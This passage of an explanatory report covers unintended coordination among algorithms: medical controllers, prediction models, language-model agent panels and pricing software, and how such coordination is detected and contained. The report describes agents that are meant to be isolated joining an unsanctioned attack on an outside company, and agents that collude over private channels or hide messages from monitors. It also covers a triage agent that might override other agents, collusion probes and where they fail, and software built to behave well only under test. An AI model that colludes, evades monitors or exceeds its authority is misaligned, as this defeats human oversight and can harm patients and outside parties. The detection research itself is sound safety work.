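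Yin and colleagues found a similar problem in a computer model of the body fitted to data from 28 sheep and 17 people. Within normal dose limits, the controllers could not reach some pairs of targets, so one or the other fell short. Without the limits, they reached both targets, but only by giving so much fluid and propofol that the simulated patient's blood flow and blood vessel resistance became unacceptable. Staff who watched only the blood pressure and the BIS would not have noticed the problem.

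*Hemodynamic Safety Assurance in Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care*, a later paper by Yin, Tivay and colleagues from the same group, tested a pair of controllers on 100 virtual patients. Each controller kept all 100 within safe limits when it worked alone, but together they pushed some patients outside those limits. The researchers then added a supervising program that could change both doses. In those patients, it reduced the average peak output of the heart from 8.5 to 6.3 litres a minute, but blood pressure typically ended about 5 mmHg below target.

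The controllers' relative speed also matters. *Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices* (Jafari Ozoumchelooei, 2026) paired fast and slow versions of each controller. The table shows the share of simulated cases that stayed within every safety limit on the way to the targets.

| | Fast sedation controller | Slow sedation controller |
|---|---|---|
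| **Fast fluid controller** | 82% | 60% |
| **Slow fluid controller** | 34% | 66% |

If a hospital with two slow controllers replaced only the sedation device with a faster one, the safe share would fall from 66% to 34%, mainly because propofol lowers blood pressure before the slow fluid controller can respond. The simulated patients also needed more treatment than with one controller alone, with median increases of at least 20% for fluid and 75% for propofol. Jafari Ozoumchelooei notes that nobody has validated these findings in patients and that the controllers were not optimised for clinical use.

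Results from real surgery are more encouraging. In a randomised trial reported by Joosten, three automatic controllers managed anaesthetic care for 44 patients, while staff managed it by hand for 43. The automated group spent less time too deeply sedated, accumulated less fluid and scored slightly better on a cognitive test a week later. Because the trial compared automated with manual care, it doesn't show whether the controllers interfered with each other. It was also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if none of the 44 patients had experienced a spiral, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

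This trial is the only one of these studies in which the algorithms treated real patients. The losses that Vaid and colleagues report and the unsafe cases in the work on paired controllers come from simulated treatment. These simulations show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how often they occur in hospitals.

### What the FDA asks of device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates closed-loop controllers as medical devices. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers analyse how a patient will respond to other treatments given at the same time, including other closed-loop devices. It also recommends that they consider side effects beyond the variable the device controls, such as the fall in blood pressure that anaesthetics cause, and design safe fallback modes that the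 device switches to when it detects a fault.

These recommendations address the right problem but are not binding. A manufacturer cannot test its device against a competitor's future product. A fallback mode that depends on detecting a fault may never start if both devices are working as designed. The guidance gives no specific advice on controllers that use machine learning, and asks manufacturers to discuss those with the agency. It covers devices that adjust treatment automatically, not programs that only warn staff, such as the mortality and kidney models.

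### Logging alerts and withholding some of them

Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record how they use their models to keep prediction viable. A useful log would include every alert, whether staff saw it and what they did next. Developers of the next model could then distinguish patients who survived after an alert from those who survived without help. The hospital would have to keep the log itself, since each vendor normally knows only about its own alerts.

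Logs don't record what would have happened without treatment. Suppose staff act on 600 of 1,000 infection alerts and ignore 400. Staff probably ignored the alerts for patients who looked well, so those 400 patients don't represent the whole group. If 25% of them die, but 40% of all 1,000 would have died without treatment, a model trained on the ignored patients would underestimate the risk for the whole group.

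*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) recommends target trial emulation for such data. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who could enter, which action an alert would trigger and when follow-up would begin. They then analyse existing records to imitate that trial as closely as possible. This prevents some errors, such as starting follow-up at different times for treated and untreated patients, but it cannot correct for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for a treatment decision.

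A hold-out group solves that problem. The hospital runs the model for every patient but hides the alerts for a few, who receive ordinary care. Because these patients are chosen at random, their death rate shows the risk without the alert.

If the alert works, however, some of these patients will die because staff did not see it. In the infection example, hiding 50 of every 1,000 alerts would cause about 10 extra deaths, assuming staff would have acted on all of them. It would also give only a rough estimate of the risk, 40% plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Hiding 200 alerts would halve the margin of error but cause about 40 extra deaths.

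Withholding the alert from some patients is easier to justify before anyone knows whether it helps, because the alert could also do harm by distracting staff or leading to unnecessary treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the hold-out group would be patients with fast-growing tumours who kept getting radiotherapy. They would risk side effects, but the comparison would save lives and expose the mistake.

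Once a hospital has good evidence that an alert saves lives, hiding it is much harder to defend. The hospital could instead introduce the alert on different wards at randomly chosen dates. Every ward would eventually get it, and the wards still waiting would provide comparison records that the alert had not yet affected. Those records would slowly go out of date as other treatments improved, but developers could still use them to check whether a later model had begun to rate the same patients as safe.

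## Groups of language-model agents that settle on a shared behaviour

The hospital models and controllers influenced each other through patients and their records. Language-model agents can also influence each other directly, by reading each other's messages. In experiments, groups of these agents tend to converge, sometimes on a preference that no agent showed at the start.

### How agreement builds on itself

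Suppose five agents must choose between two diagnoses for the same patient. Each is right 70% of the time when it works alone, and their errors are independent. If they answer before seeing each other's answers, the majority is right about 84% of the time. All five agree in about 17% of cases, and when they do, they are wrong about once in 70 times.

Now suppose the agents answer in turn, and each reads the earlier answers first. If the first two agree, the third reasonably goes along with them, even if it would have answered differently, because their two opinions outweigh its own. The fourth and fifth do the same. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two agents are in the same position as the first two.

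The majority is still right about 82% of the time, so an accuracy test would show little difference. But all five agents now agree in 58% of cases, and about one in six of these unanimous answers is wrong. When a doctor sees five matching diagnoses, only two are independent opinions, and the other three are copies. Real panels may do worse than this example, because agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes.

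Agreement is useful when any shared answer would do, such as a common date format, or when discussion brings out evidence, as when one agent points out a laboratory result that the others missed and they look again. It is premature when the agents settle on an answer before any of them has checked it against the evidence. The final answer alone does not show which of these happened.

### Conventions in the naming game

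Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied the simplest case, in which any shared answer works. They used the naming game, which researchers had already tested with human volunteers. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

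Each agent's prompt describes a game with one partner and lists the agent's last five games. It doesn't mention a group, and nobody rewards the group for agreeing. Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters still settled on a single letter with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama). Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

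The researchers then reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier games showed no significant preference for either letter, but most groups settled on M.

| Model | Agents choosing M on their first move | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 |

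The evidence for Claude is weak, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The Llama results are far too uneven to be chance.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the third move. After a match, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. These habits favour neither letter. But an agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across all likely histories, agents chose M on 56% of third moves. M then produced more matches, which made agents more likely to keep using it.

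Each agent therefore already had the bias, but showed it only in response to histories that arise in a group. A tester who asked a single agent to pick a letter would have missed it. Supplying invented histories could have revealed it, but the tester would have had to know which ones to try.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other one. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

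| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

Claude's threshold of 21% is close to the 25% found in an earlier experiment with people. The thresholds for the Llama models range from 2% of the group to 67%, which is a majority. The 2% figure comes from only three runs, in which agents remembered three games instead of five, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents.

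With a low threshold, one faulty or hijacked agent could change the behaviour of a large group. However, the agents were only choosing between two letters, which had no consequences, and every group consisted of copies of one model paired at random. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave more realistic conventions, mixed groups and structured networks to future work.

### Medical panels that diagnose by discussion

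In medicine, the agents must find the correct answer, not just agree on one. Developers have built panels in which language-model agents play specialists and discuss a case. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a panel in which a separate agent summarises the discussion. Each specialist reads the summary and the others' latest diagnoses, then keeps or changes its own. The specialists also test their diagnoses by altering a finding in the case and measuring how far their confidence falls.

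The panel adopts a diagnosis as soon as a majority of its specialist agents agree on it. If no majority forms after a set number of rounds, a judge agent decides. Stopping at a majority saves time, but in a panel of five, three agents that make the same mistake can end the discussion before the other two persuade any of them to change their answer.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared six designs for panels of agents with single models. The panels answered multiple-choice questions about patients, medical research and images, across 14,400 cases. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all the agents in a panel ran on the same one.

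Discussion improved accuracy for some of the 24 combinations of model and question set. In many others the panels did worse than one model alone, typically where that model was already strong. This may be because a strong model has more right answers to lose. If discussion corrected 20% of wrong answers but spoiled 5% of right ones, a model that is right 60% of the time would improve to 65%, whereas one that is right 90% of the time would fall to 87.5%.

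Zhu and colleagues also had a language model audit the discussions for ten kinds of failure, including these four:

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| The panel relies on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent reports a finding that the case does not support | 16.6% |
| The panel keeps a wrong majority answer over a correct minority view | 5.1% |

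Repetition does no harm when the first view was right, so the 5.1% figure measures harm more directly than the 98.4% figure. It probably understates how often a lone correct agent is overruled, because the total includes cases with no such agent. If a correct minority appeared in 10% of cases, for example, the panels would have overruled it in about half of those cases.

Panels lost correct minority views in about 4% of first-round summaries and decisions, and in 17 to 19% of second- and third-round ones. Longer discussion may not be the cause, because several of the designs stop when the agents agree, which leaves the disputed cases for later rounds.

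The auditor was also stricter than human experts. Clinicians checked 200 of the failures it reported and rejected 48, so the reported rates for common failures are probably too high. They also found six failures among 200 instances it had passed. For rare failures, such as a lost minority view, these missed cases could offset the false alarms.

In one case, an agent chose the correct answer to a question about a pathology image but mistook the label on the specimen for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer. In another case, a radiology agent noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal, and the summary followed the majority.

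Following the specialist would not have been a reliable rule either. When a panel discussed a pelvic scan, two specialists held to one answer, but the summarising agent adopted a different one because it came from the agent labelled Radiology. In these panels, the radiologist and the surgeon are the same model with different instructions and no extra training for either role.

*Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) calls early agreement of this kind "Silent Agreement" and proposes adding a "catfish agent" to challenge the others. Panels with this agent largely outperformed single models and earlier panel designs on 12 sets of medical questions. This suggests that early agreement had made the panels less accurate, although the evidence comes from the method's inventors. A committed dissenter could also persuade a panel to abandon a correct answer.

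All these findings come from test questions with known answers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such questions leave out patients' preferences, changes in their test results and conversations with staff. A real doctor might catch some of the panels' mistakes, or might trust a unanimous answer too much.

### Errors and patient data passing between agents

Agents can also reinforce a mistake without discussing it, if each acts on the output of the one before. *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026), a news article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, gives the example of an emergency department with three agents. One examines X-rays for broken bones, another assigns rooms, and the third helps to decide who gets treatment first. If the first mistakes a complex fracture for a simple one, the other two may both treat the patient as less urgent without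 having looked at the X-ray.

Athni also warns that agents could share patient data with each other unintentionally, or keep traces of it after a task is finished. For example, a scheduling agent may need only the length of a patient's appointment. If the triage agent sends it the full medical note, the scheduling agent might include the patient's psychiatric history in a message to a transport company. An attacker who took control of one agent could also use it to request records from the others.

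Some of these exchanges will cross organisational boundaries. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. A hospital can limit what its agents send to an insurer, but it cannot directly control what the insurer's agents do with the data.

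Athni is also concerned that one agent could come to dominate the others. A triage agent, for example, might begin to override the agents that make diagnoses or allocate beds, even though nobody gave it that authority.

These warnings rest on analogy rather than on events observed in clinics. Athni bases them mainly on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, where agents repeated and amplified each other's misleading posts and some appeared to become leaders. Athni acknowledges that people prompted many of the most sensational discussions there. Most autonomous medical systems are still in development or pilot tests, so researchers have had little opportunity to observe such failures in hospitals. The chain of errors is the most plausible hazard because it requires only that agents accept each other's output, as the agents in Zhu and colleagues' panels often did.

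### Imitation of training text or of each other

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer a simpler explanation of the naming game results. The agents may be reproducing known results, because language models learn from text that includes published research on such games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the software makes agreement easier by cutting each agent's list of words to the one that last matched.

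Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that agreement within pairs does not explain agreement across a group. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. When they questioned the models in a similar way, every model assumed it had a single partner. Recall of published research also cannot easily explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M, or why committed agents could overturn a settled convention.

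Both explanations can be partly right. Training presumably taught the models to repeat what works, and it may also have caused Llama 3.1's uneven response to failure. These tendencies then led the agents to settle on the same letter as they interacted. People also bring learned habits to such games. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts.

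The way to prevent a panel of agents from agreeing on a wrong diagnosis depends on why they agree. If the agents copied each other, developers could have each one give a final answer before it sees the others'. If the agents share a mistake from training, this would not help, because each would make the same mistake alone. The panel would then need a model that makes different mistakes, or a doctor to examine the scan.

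Running the agents without messages helps separate these causes. If they still give the same wrong answer, the messages did not cause it. In the naming game, agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often, so the agreement must have developed through their exchanges.

Keeping agents apart prevents coordination only if the separation holds. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents that were meant to be isolated joined an unsanctioned attack on an outside company in July 2026.

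## How unintended coordination is detected

Investigators could reconstruct the July 2026 attack because OpenAI ran all the agents and had records of their messages. When systems belong to different organisations, each organisation usually has records of only its own systems. Each system may also pass its own tests, as the booksellers' programs would have. Eisen could work out both booksellers' pricing rules only because their prices were public, whereas a hospital cannot see the rules in an insurer's review software. The methods for detecting coordination differ mainly in whose records they need.

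### Market screens

A market screen is a statistical search for prices that competition would be unlikely to produce. It needs prices from most sellers in a market over time, and ideally their costs, but no access to their software. It identifies markets to investigate but does not prove collusion.

One kind of screen checks for unusually stable prices. Competing sellers normally change their prices as costs and demand change, while sellers that have settled on a shared high price may not. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the price divided by its average. Suppose petrol averages $1.60 in one town with a standard deviation of 8 cents (5%), and $1.75 in another with a standard deviation of 1.75 cents (1%). If wholesale costs varied equally in both, the second town's prices should be investigated further.

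Screening for stable prices detects human cartels better than it detects coordination between pricing programs, which often settled on repeating price cycles in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. Prices can also be stable without coordination. For example, an insurer that needs a regulator's approval for each rate change will not change its rates often.

Another screen checks whether margins change abruptly after sellers adopt pricing software. Suppose margins rise from 8 to 11 cents a litre in towns where all the sellers adopted it, and from 8 to 9 cents in towns where none did. Costs or demand probably explain the 1 cent rise common to both groups, which leaves 2 cents that the software may explain. The study of German petrol stations relied on this kind of comparison. The method requires adoption dates, and it fails if every seller adopts the software at the same time.

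Procurement auctions are easier to screen because the organiser has every bid. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reports that Chassang and colleagues applied a test for competitive bidding to real auctions in 2022. The test needs every firm's bidding history, and most retail markets have no equivalent record.

### The regret test

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that needs records from only one seller at a time. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned with different prices, given what everyone else did. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, considers what would have happened if the seller had replaced each price it used with another, every time it used it:

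calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round. The symbol σ stands for a replacement rule, such as charging $8 whenever the seller charged $10.

Suppose a product costs $4 to supply and the seller can charge $6, $8 or $10. Demand is strong in rounds 1 and 3 and weak in rounds 2 and 4. In round 1, the seller charges $10 and 40 customers buy, for a profit of 40 × ($10 − $4) = $240. At a price of $8, the seller would have had 70 customers and a profit of $280.

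| Round | Price charged | Profit at $6 | Profit at $8 | Profit at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $180 | $280 | $240 |
| 2 | $6 | $120 | $60 | $0 |
| 3 | $10 | $180 | $280 | $240 |
| 4 | $6 | $120 | $60 | $0 |

The seller earned $720. Charging $8 whenever it charged $10 would have earned it $40 more in each of two rounds, and replacing $6 with any other price would not have increased its earnings. Its calibrated regret is therefore $80 ÷ 4 = $20 a round.

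A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Here that price is $8, which would have earned $680, less than the seller made. External regret therefore does not detect the seller's overpricing when demand is strong, because its skill at spotting weak demand makes up for it. Hartline and colleagues give a similar example in which one seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. The seller could not earn more by charging all customers one price, but it could by lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60.

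A seller with low calibrated regret is already charging about the most profitable price it can, given its rivals' prices. If every seller does this, none is keeping its price high in the hope that the others will do the same. High regret means a seller is passing up profit, perhaps because it expects rivals to punish a price cut. In the earlier example, an insurer earning 18 could have earned 24 by undercutting its rival, so its regret is 6, with no deduction for the punishment that would have followed. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise treats low swap regret as a standard that a seller can meet alone and an auditor can check from data.

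#### How the audit works

Real records show only what a seller sold at the price it charged, so an auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, do this for programs that choose prices partly at random. The program logs each price, the resulting sales and the probability with which it chose each price. The audit then has four steps:

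1. The auditor estimates sales at every price. If the program had a 10% chance of charging $8, did so and sold 70 units, the auditor enters 700 for $8 in that round, and zero in rounds where the program happened to charge something else. Over many rounds, the average comes out near 70. For a price the program never uses, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the next lower price it does use, since a higher price should not sell more.
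2. The auditor finds the most profitable replacement for each price and adds up the gains.
3. The auditor repeats this for every cost that the regulator considers plausible and keeps the lowest regret.
4. The auditor adds a margin for error and compares the total with a threshold. The seller passes or fails.

The seller thus gets the benefit of the doubt about its costs but not about missing data.

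The audit may need a very large amount of data. Suppose there are five possible prices, the program uses each at least 10% of the time, the threshold is 1% of the highest price, and the regulator wants 95% confidence. The formula guarantees a reliable result after about 418 million rounds, or nearly 48,000 years of hourly prices. This is a worst-case figure, so less data may often be enough. A very large online seller could also count each customer as a round. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is better suited to fast online markets.

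Uncertainty about costs is another weakness. In a simulation, two Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's true cost was 0.10, which gave an estimated regret of about 0.012. If the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who accepted 0.30 as plausible would not.

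#### Disputes over low regret

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the idea that low-regret programs keep a market competitive. It shows that prices can rise above the competitive level even if neither seller threatens the other. If the first seller uses such a program and a second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices will end up above that level and the first seller will benefit too.

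Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would have high regret and fail the audit. The two sellers cannot keep prices above the competitive level if both have vanishing calibrated regret. This answers the objection only if the regulator audits every seller, so one seller passing the audit is weak evidence about the whole market.

The test can also fail sellers that are not colluding, such as one whose program sets prices badly. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to get. A harder objection is that US law generally lets a seller consider how its rivals will react. In their 2024 paper, they quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Requiring low regret would in effect give that order to every firm that prices by algorithm, so a regulator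 would probably need a new law to do it.

### Joint simulation before deployment

Developers can also run copies of the systems together before anyone uses them. They need the software or a faithful copy of it, a model of the patient, market or battlefield, and a list of limits that the systems must not break. They first run each system with a partner that does not react, then run the systems together from the same starting point. They can also disturb one system slightly and record how the disturbance grows or shrinks. From these runs, they estimate the loop gain and the share of runs in which a system breaks a limit. The work on paired fluid and sedation controllers used this method.

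Two companies that refuse to share their software could still run part of the test. Each would measure how strongly its own system responds to a scripted move and disclose only that number. The two numbers are enough to calculate the loop gain. But the companies would have to try moves of several sizes. Calvano and colleagues found a 13% response, which is 6.5 times a 2% price cut but only 0.65 times a 20% cut, so a single trial could have suggested either a runaway price war or a harmless exchange.

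The main weakness of simulation tests is that the algorithms a system is tested with may differ from those it interacts with in use. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion learned with one algorithm broke down with another, so a simulation can show coordination that would not occur in use, as well as miss coordination that would. The tests are also hard to keep up to date. In a market with 20 programs, updating one means repeating 19 of the 190 pairwise tests.

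A joint simulation can reveal a dangerous interaction but cannot rule one out, partly because the simulated conditions may be wrong too. Hartline and colleagues point out that pricing programs take in so much changing data that a regulator could test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A company could also design its software to behave well only under test conditions, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' emissions controls.

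### Measuring coordination among language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents leave detailed records, but similar behaviour is not enough to show that they are coordinating, since they may act alike because they receive the same information. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure the coordination that shared information does not explain.

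In his experiment, ten agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's numbers and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 300 and each agent proposes 25, the total of 250 is too low. If every agent then adds 10, the total of 350 is too high. If every agent then subtracts 10, the total returns to 250. To succeed, the agents have to respond differently from each other.

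Riedl's measures look for synergy, meaning information that the agents provide together but not separately. In the simplest case, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 only if they differ. Either choice alone is no help in predicting the outcome, but the two together determine it. One of his measures for the whole group is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's contribution to it, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information each agent's contribution gives on its own.

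Because small samples can produce a positive value by chance, Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which proposal. Another shifts the agents' records in time, so each agent keeps its own pattern but no longer lines up with the others. A higher value in the real records suggests that the agents' behaviour is coordinated.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. On this measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups reached the usual 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce, yet the combined result was highly significant. The method may therefore show that a type of agent tends to coordinate, but it could not reliably identify a particular group that coordinates. It also does not distinguish harmful coordination from good teamwork. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends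 tests of this kind for anyone who claims that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

#### Audits for collusion

Other researchers look directly for agents that benefit at the group's expense. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals, and scored every possible outcome. They then opened a private channel between two of the agents without telling the pair to favour themselves.

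Their main measure, coalition advantage, is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. If the others could each have gained 5 more points by acting differently, and each member of the pair only 2, the advantage is 3. A separate language model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

The private channel increased the pair's advantage for 11 of the 19 models tested, but raised the rating by a point or more for only 2. This suggests that an auditor who reads only the messages may miss coordination visible in the agents' actions. However, the count of 11 includes increases of any size, and chance alone would produce nine or ten. When the researchers told the pair to favour themselves, both measures rose for 15 of the 19 models. The audit also requires the auditor to know in advance which agents to suspect.

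Agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so some monitors examine the models' internal computations instead. A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it writes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees in which some agents had instructions to collude. On a card game not used in training, the best method for each of four models had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes worked less well on collusion that arose without instructions. Reading the transcripts would have revealed little in one such setting, because the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

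Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer an explanation for the near-perfect scores. They added agents that were told to collude but refused. The published probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing, so it had mostly learned to detect the instruction. This is a serious problem for detecting unintended coordination, which involves no such instruction.

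They also trained a probe on agents that all received the same instruction and chose whether to follow it. The table compares this probe with two other monitors, each set to raise false alarms in 1% of groups that were not colluding.

| Monitor | What it mainly detects | Collusion attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of the agents' public positions | Open support for the colluders' option | 5% |
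| Probe trained on free choices | The decision to collude | 45% |
| Live alarm | The arrival of the instruction | 93% |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if collusion is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 groups of agents and 100 of them collude. The probe trained on free choices would catch 45 of the 100 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be correct.

In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to pursue a collusive goal instead of stating it in a prompt. Their probes identified these agents with an AUC of 0.995. This setup is closer to unintended coordination than one with explicit instructions, but the researchers still chose the goal.

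### Who has the data in each domain

Reid and colleagues classify groups of agents by how much common governance they have. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may operate under agreed rules, or the agents may interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. As common governance weakens, each organisation can control less by itself and can usually see less.

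A hospital has both the alerts and the patients' outcomes, so it can already use joint simulation, replaying past admissions with two models running together, much as Vaid and colleagues did with intensive care data. It can also look for breaks, or sudden changes, in a model's accuracy. If mortality alerts become less accurate soon after a kidney model goes live, staff have good reason to investigate. They would also have to check deaths, because the kidney model may be saving patients who were correctly flagged as likely to die. Researchers have used these methods, but there appears to be no published evidence that hospitals use them routinely.

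A hospital that uses a panel of language-model agents can check it for unintended coordination by rerunning cases without messages between the agents. Probes are less practical because they require access to a model's internal computations, which companies that sell models as an online service generally do not provide.

**Medical billing.** Insurers and researchers already look for changes in billing around the time that hospitals adopt new software. The study of AI scribes in San Francisco is the strongest example, because its data showed which physicians had adopted them. These studies mostly observe providers. To detect a feedback loop between providers and insurers, someone would have to combine the dates when hospitals changed their coding software with the dates when insurers changed their review rules.

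Insurance regulators can demand pricing records, so they can already screen for breaks in pricing wherever insurers file their premiums and expected claims. They would also have to ask which pricing software each insurer uses and when it started using it. If many insurers use the same vendor, regulators could get much of this information from that vendor. Competition authorities have long used price screens against ordinary cartels, but there appears to be no published insurance study comparable to the one on petrol stations.

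The regret test is further from practical use. Insurance filings would help narrow the range of plausible costs, but approved premiums do not vary at random. The test also assumes a fixed cost per sale, whereas expected claims differ between customers. Hartline and colleagues have tried their audit on simulated sellers, and no insurance regulator appears to have adopted it.

**Military systems.** A military cannot inspect an opponent's software or demand its records, and crises are too rare and too varied for statistical screens or regret tests. The only method usable today is to simulate the military's own system together with a guess at the opponent's. Wargames and crisis simulations with language models are early versions of this. Suppose a military knows that its own system answers each move with 0.9 times the force, and estimates that the opponent's answers with between 0.8 and 1.4 times.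 The loop gain, which is the product of the two, could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.26. An exchange dies out if the gain is below 1 and escalates if it is above 1, so the simulation could not show which would happen.

Researchers publish some of these exercises, but militaries may also run secret ones with the weapons they deploy. Allies, unlike opponents, can test their real systems together, which could reveal failures like the Patriot shootings. The best evidence about an opponent's system comes from watching how it responds in real encounters, but its operators may use different settings in peacetime than in war.

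## How unintended coordination can be prevented or contained

Militaries, hospitals, insurers and online sellers can change their own systems even when they cannot measure how other parties' systems react, so many of the available measures limit how strongly or quickly a single system reacts. Other measures apply to the people who approve the system's decisions or to the tools that competitors share. Laws and treaties could set rules for every system in a market or a war, but most existing ones deal with each system separately.

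### Limits on how a system reacts

The most direct remedy for a reaction loop is to lower the loop gain, which one side can do alone. In the earlier example, a military whose system answered each move with 0.9 times the force faced a gain of up to 1.26. If it lowers its own factor to 0.7, the gain is at most 0.98, so an exchange dies out as long as the opponent's responses stay within the estimated range. But the military's replies are always weaker than the attacks, and the estimated range may be wrong.

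A fixed limit works without an estimate of how the other algorithm will behave. If bordeebook's program had capped the price of the fly book at $100, its price would have stopped there and profnath's at $99.83. A cap contains a price spiral but does not prevent it, since the two formulas would still have raised both prices to those levels.

Delays leave the gain unchanged but give people more time between rounds. They do the least harm when they apply only to escalation. For example, a ship's software could wait a minute before switching on its fire-control radar but switch it off immediately. Even this delay could endanger the ship if an approaching drone is attacking. A delay can also be dangerous if only one of two interacting systems has it. In Jafari Ozoumchelooei's simulations, a fast sedation controller with a slow fluid controller was the least safe combination.

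Random delays help when systems act at the same time without reacting to each other, like the car chargers that all switch on at 2 a.m. Chiodo and Müller point out that British electricity suppliers can use the broadcast schedule to prepare for the surge in demand when viewers put their kettles on after a popular programme. Suppliers have no such schedule for chargers. Since 2022, British regulations have required new home chargers to wait for a random period, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond to a signal to start. If a million 7-kilowatt chargers started together, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts. If their starts were spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 12 megawatts a second.

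A circuit breaker stops the interaction between algorithms once it passes a threshold. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash is the most encouraging case, but a threshold can also set off a rush to act before it is reached. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began pausing trading for 15 minutes when the main share index moved by 5%, and closing for the day when it moved by 7%. Traders who feared they would soon be unable to sell apparently sold early. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. A commander who expected an automatic ceasefire might likewise attack to gain ground before it began.

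A circuit breaker for medical billing would be easier to arrange because hospitals and insurers already have contracts with each other. They could agree that after two automated rounds about the same request, a clinician from each side must discuss it by phone. PHTI estimates that each round costs the two sides a combined $60 to $80, so the two automated rounds would cost at most $160.

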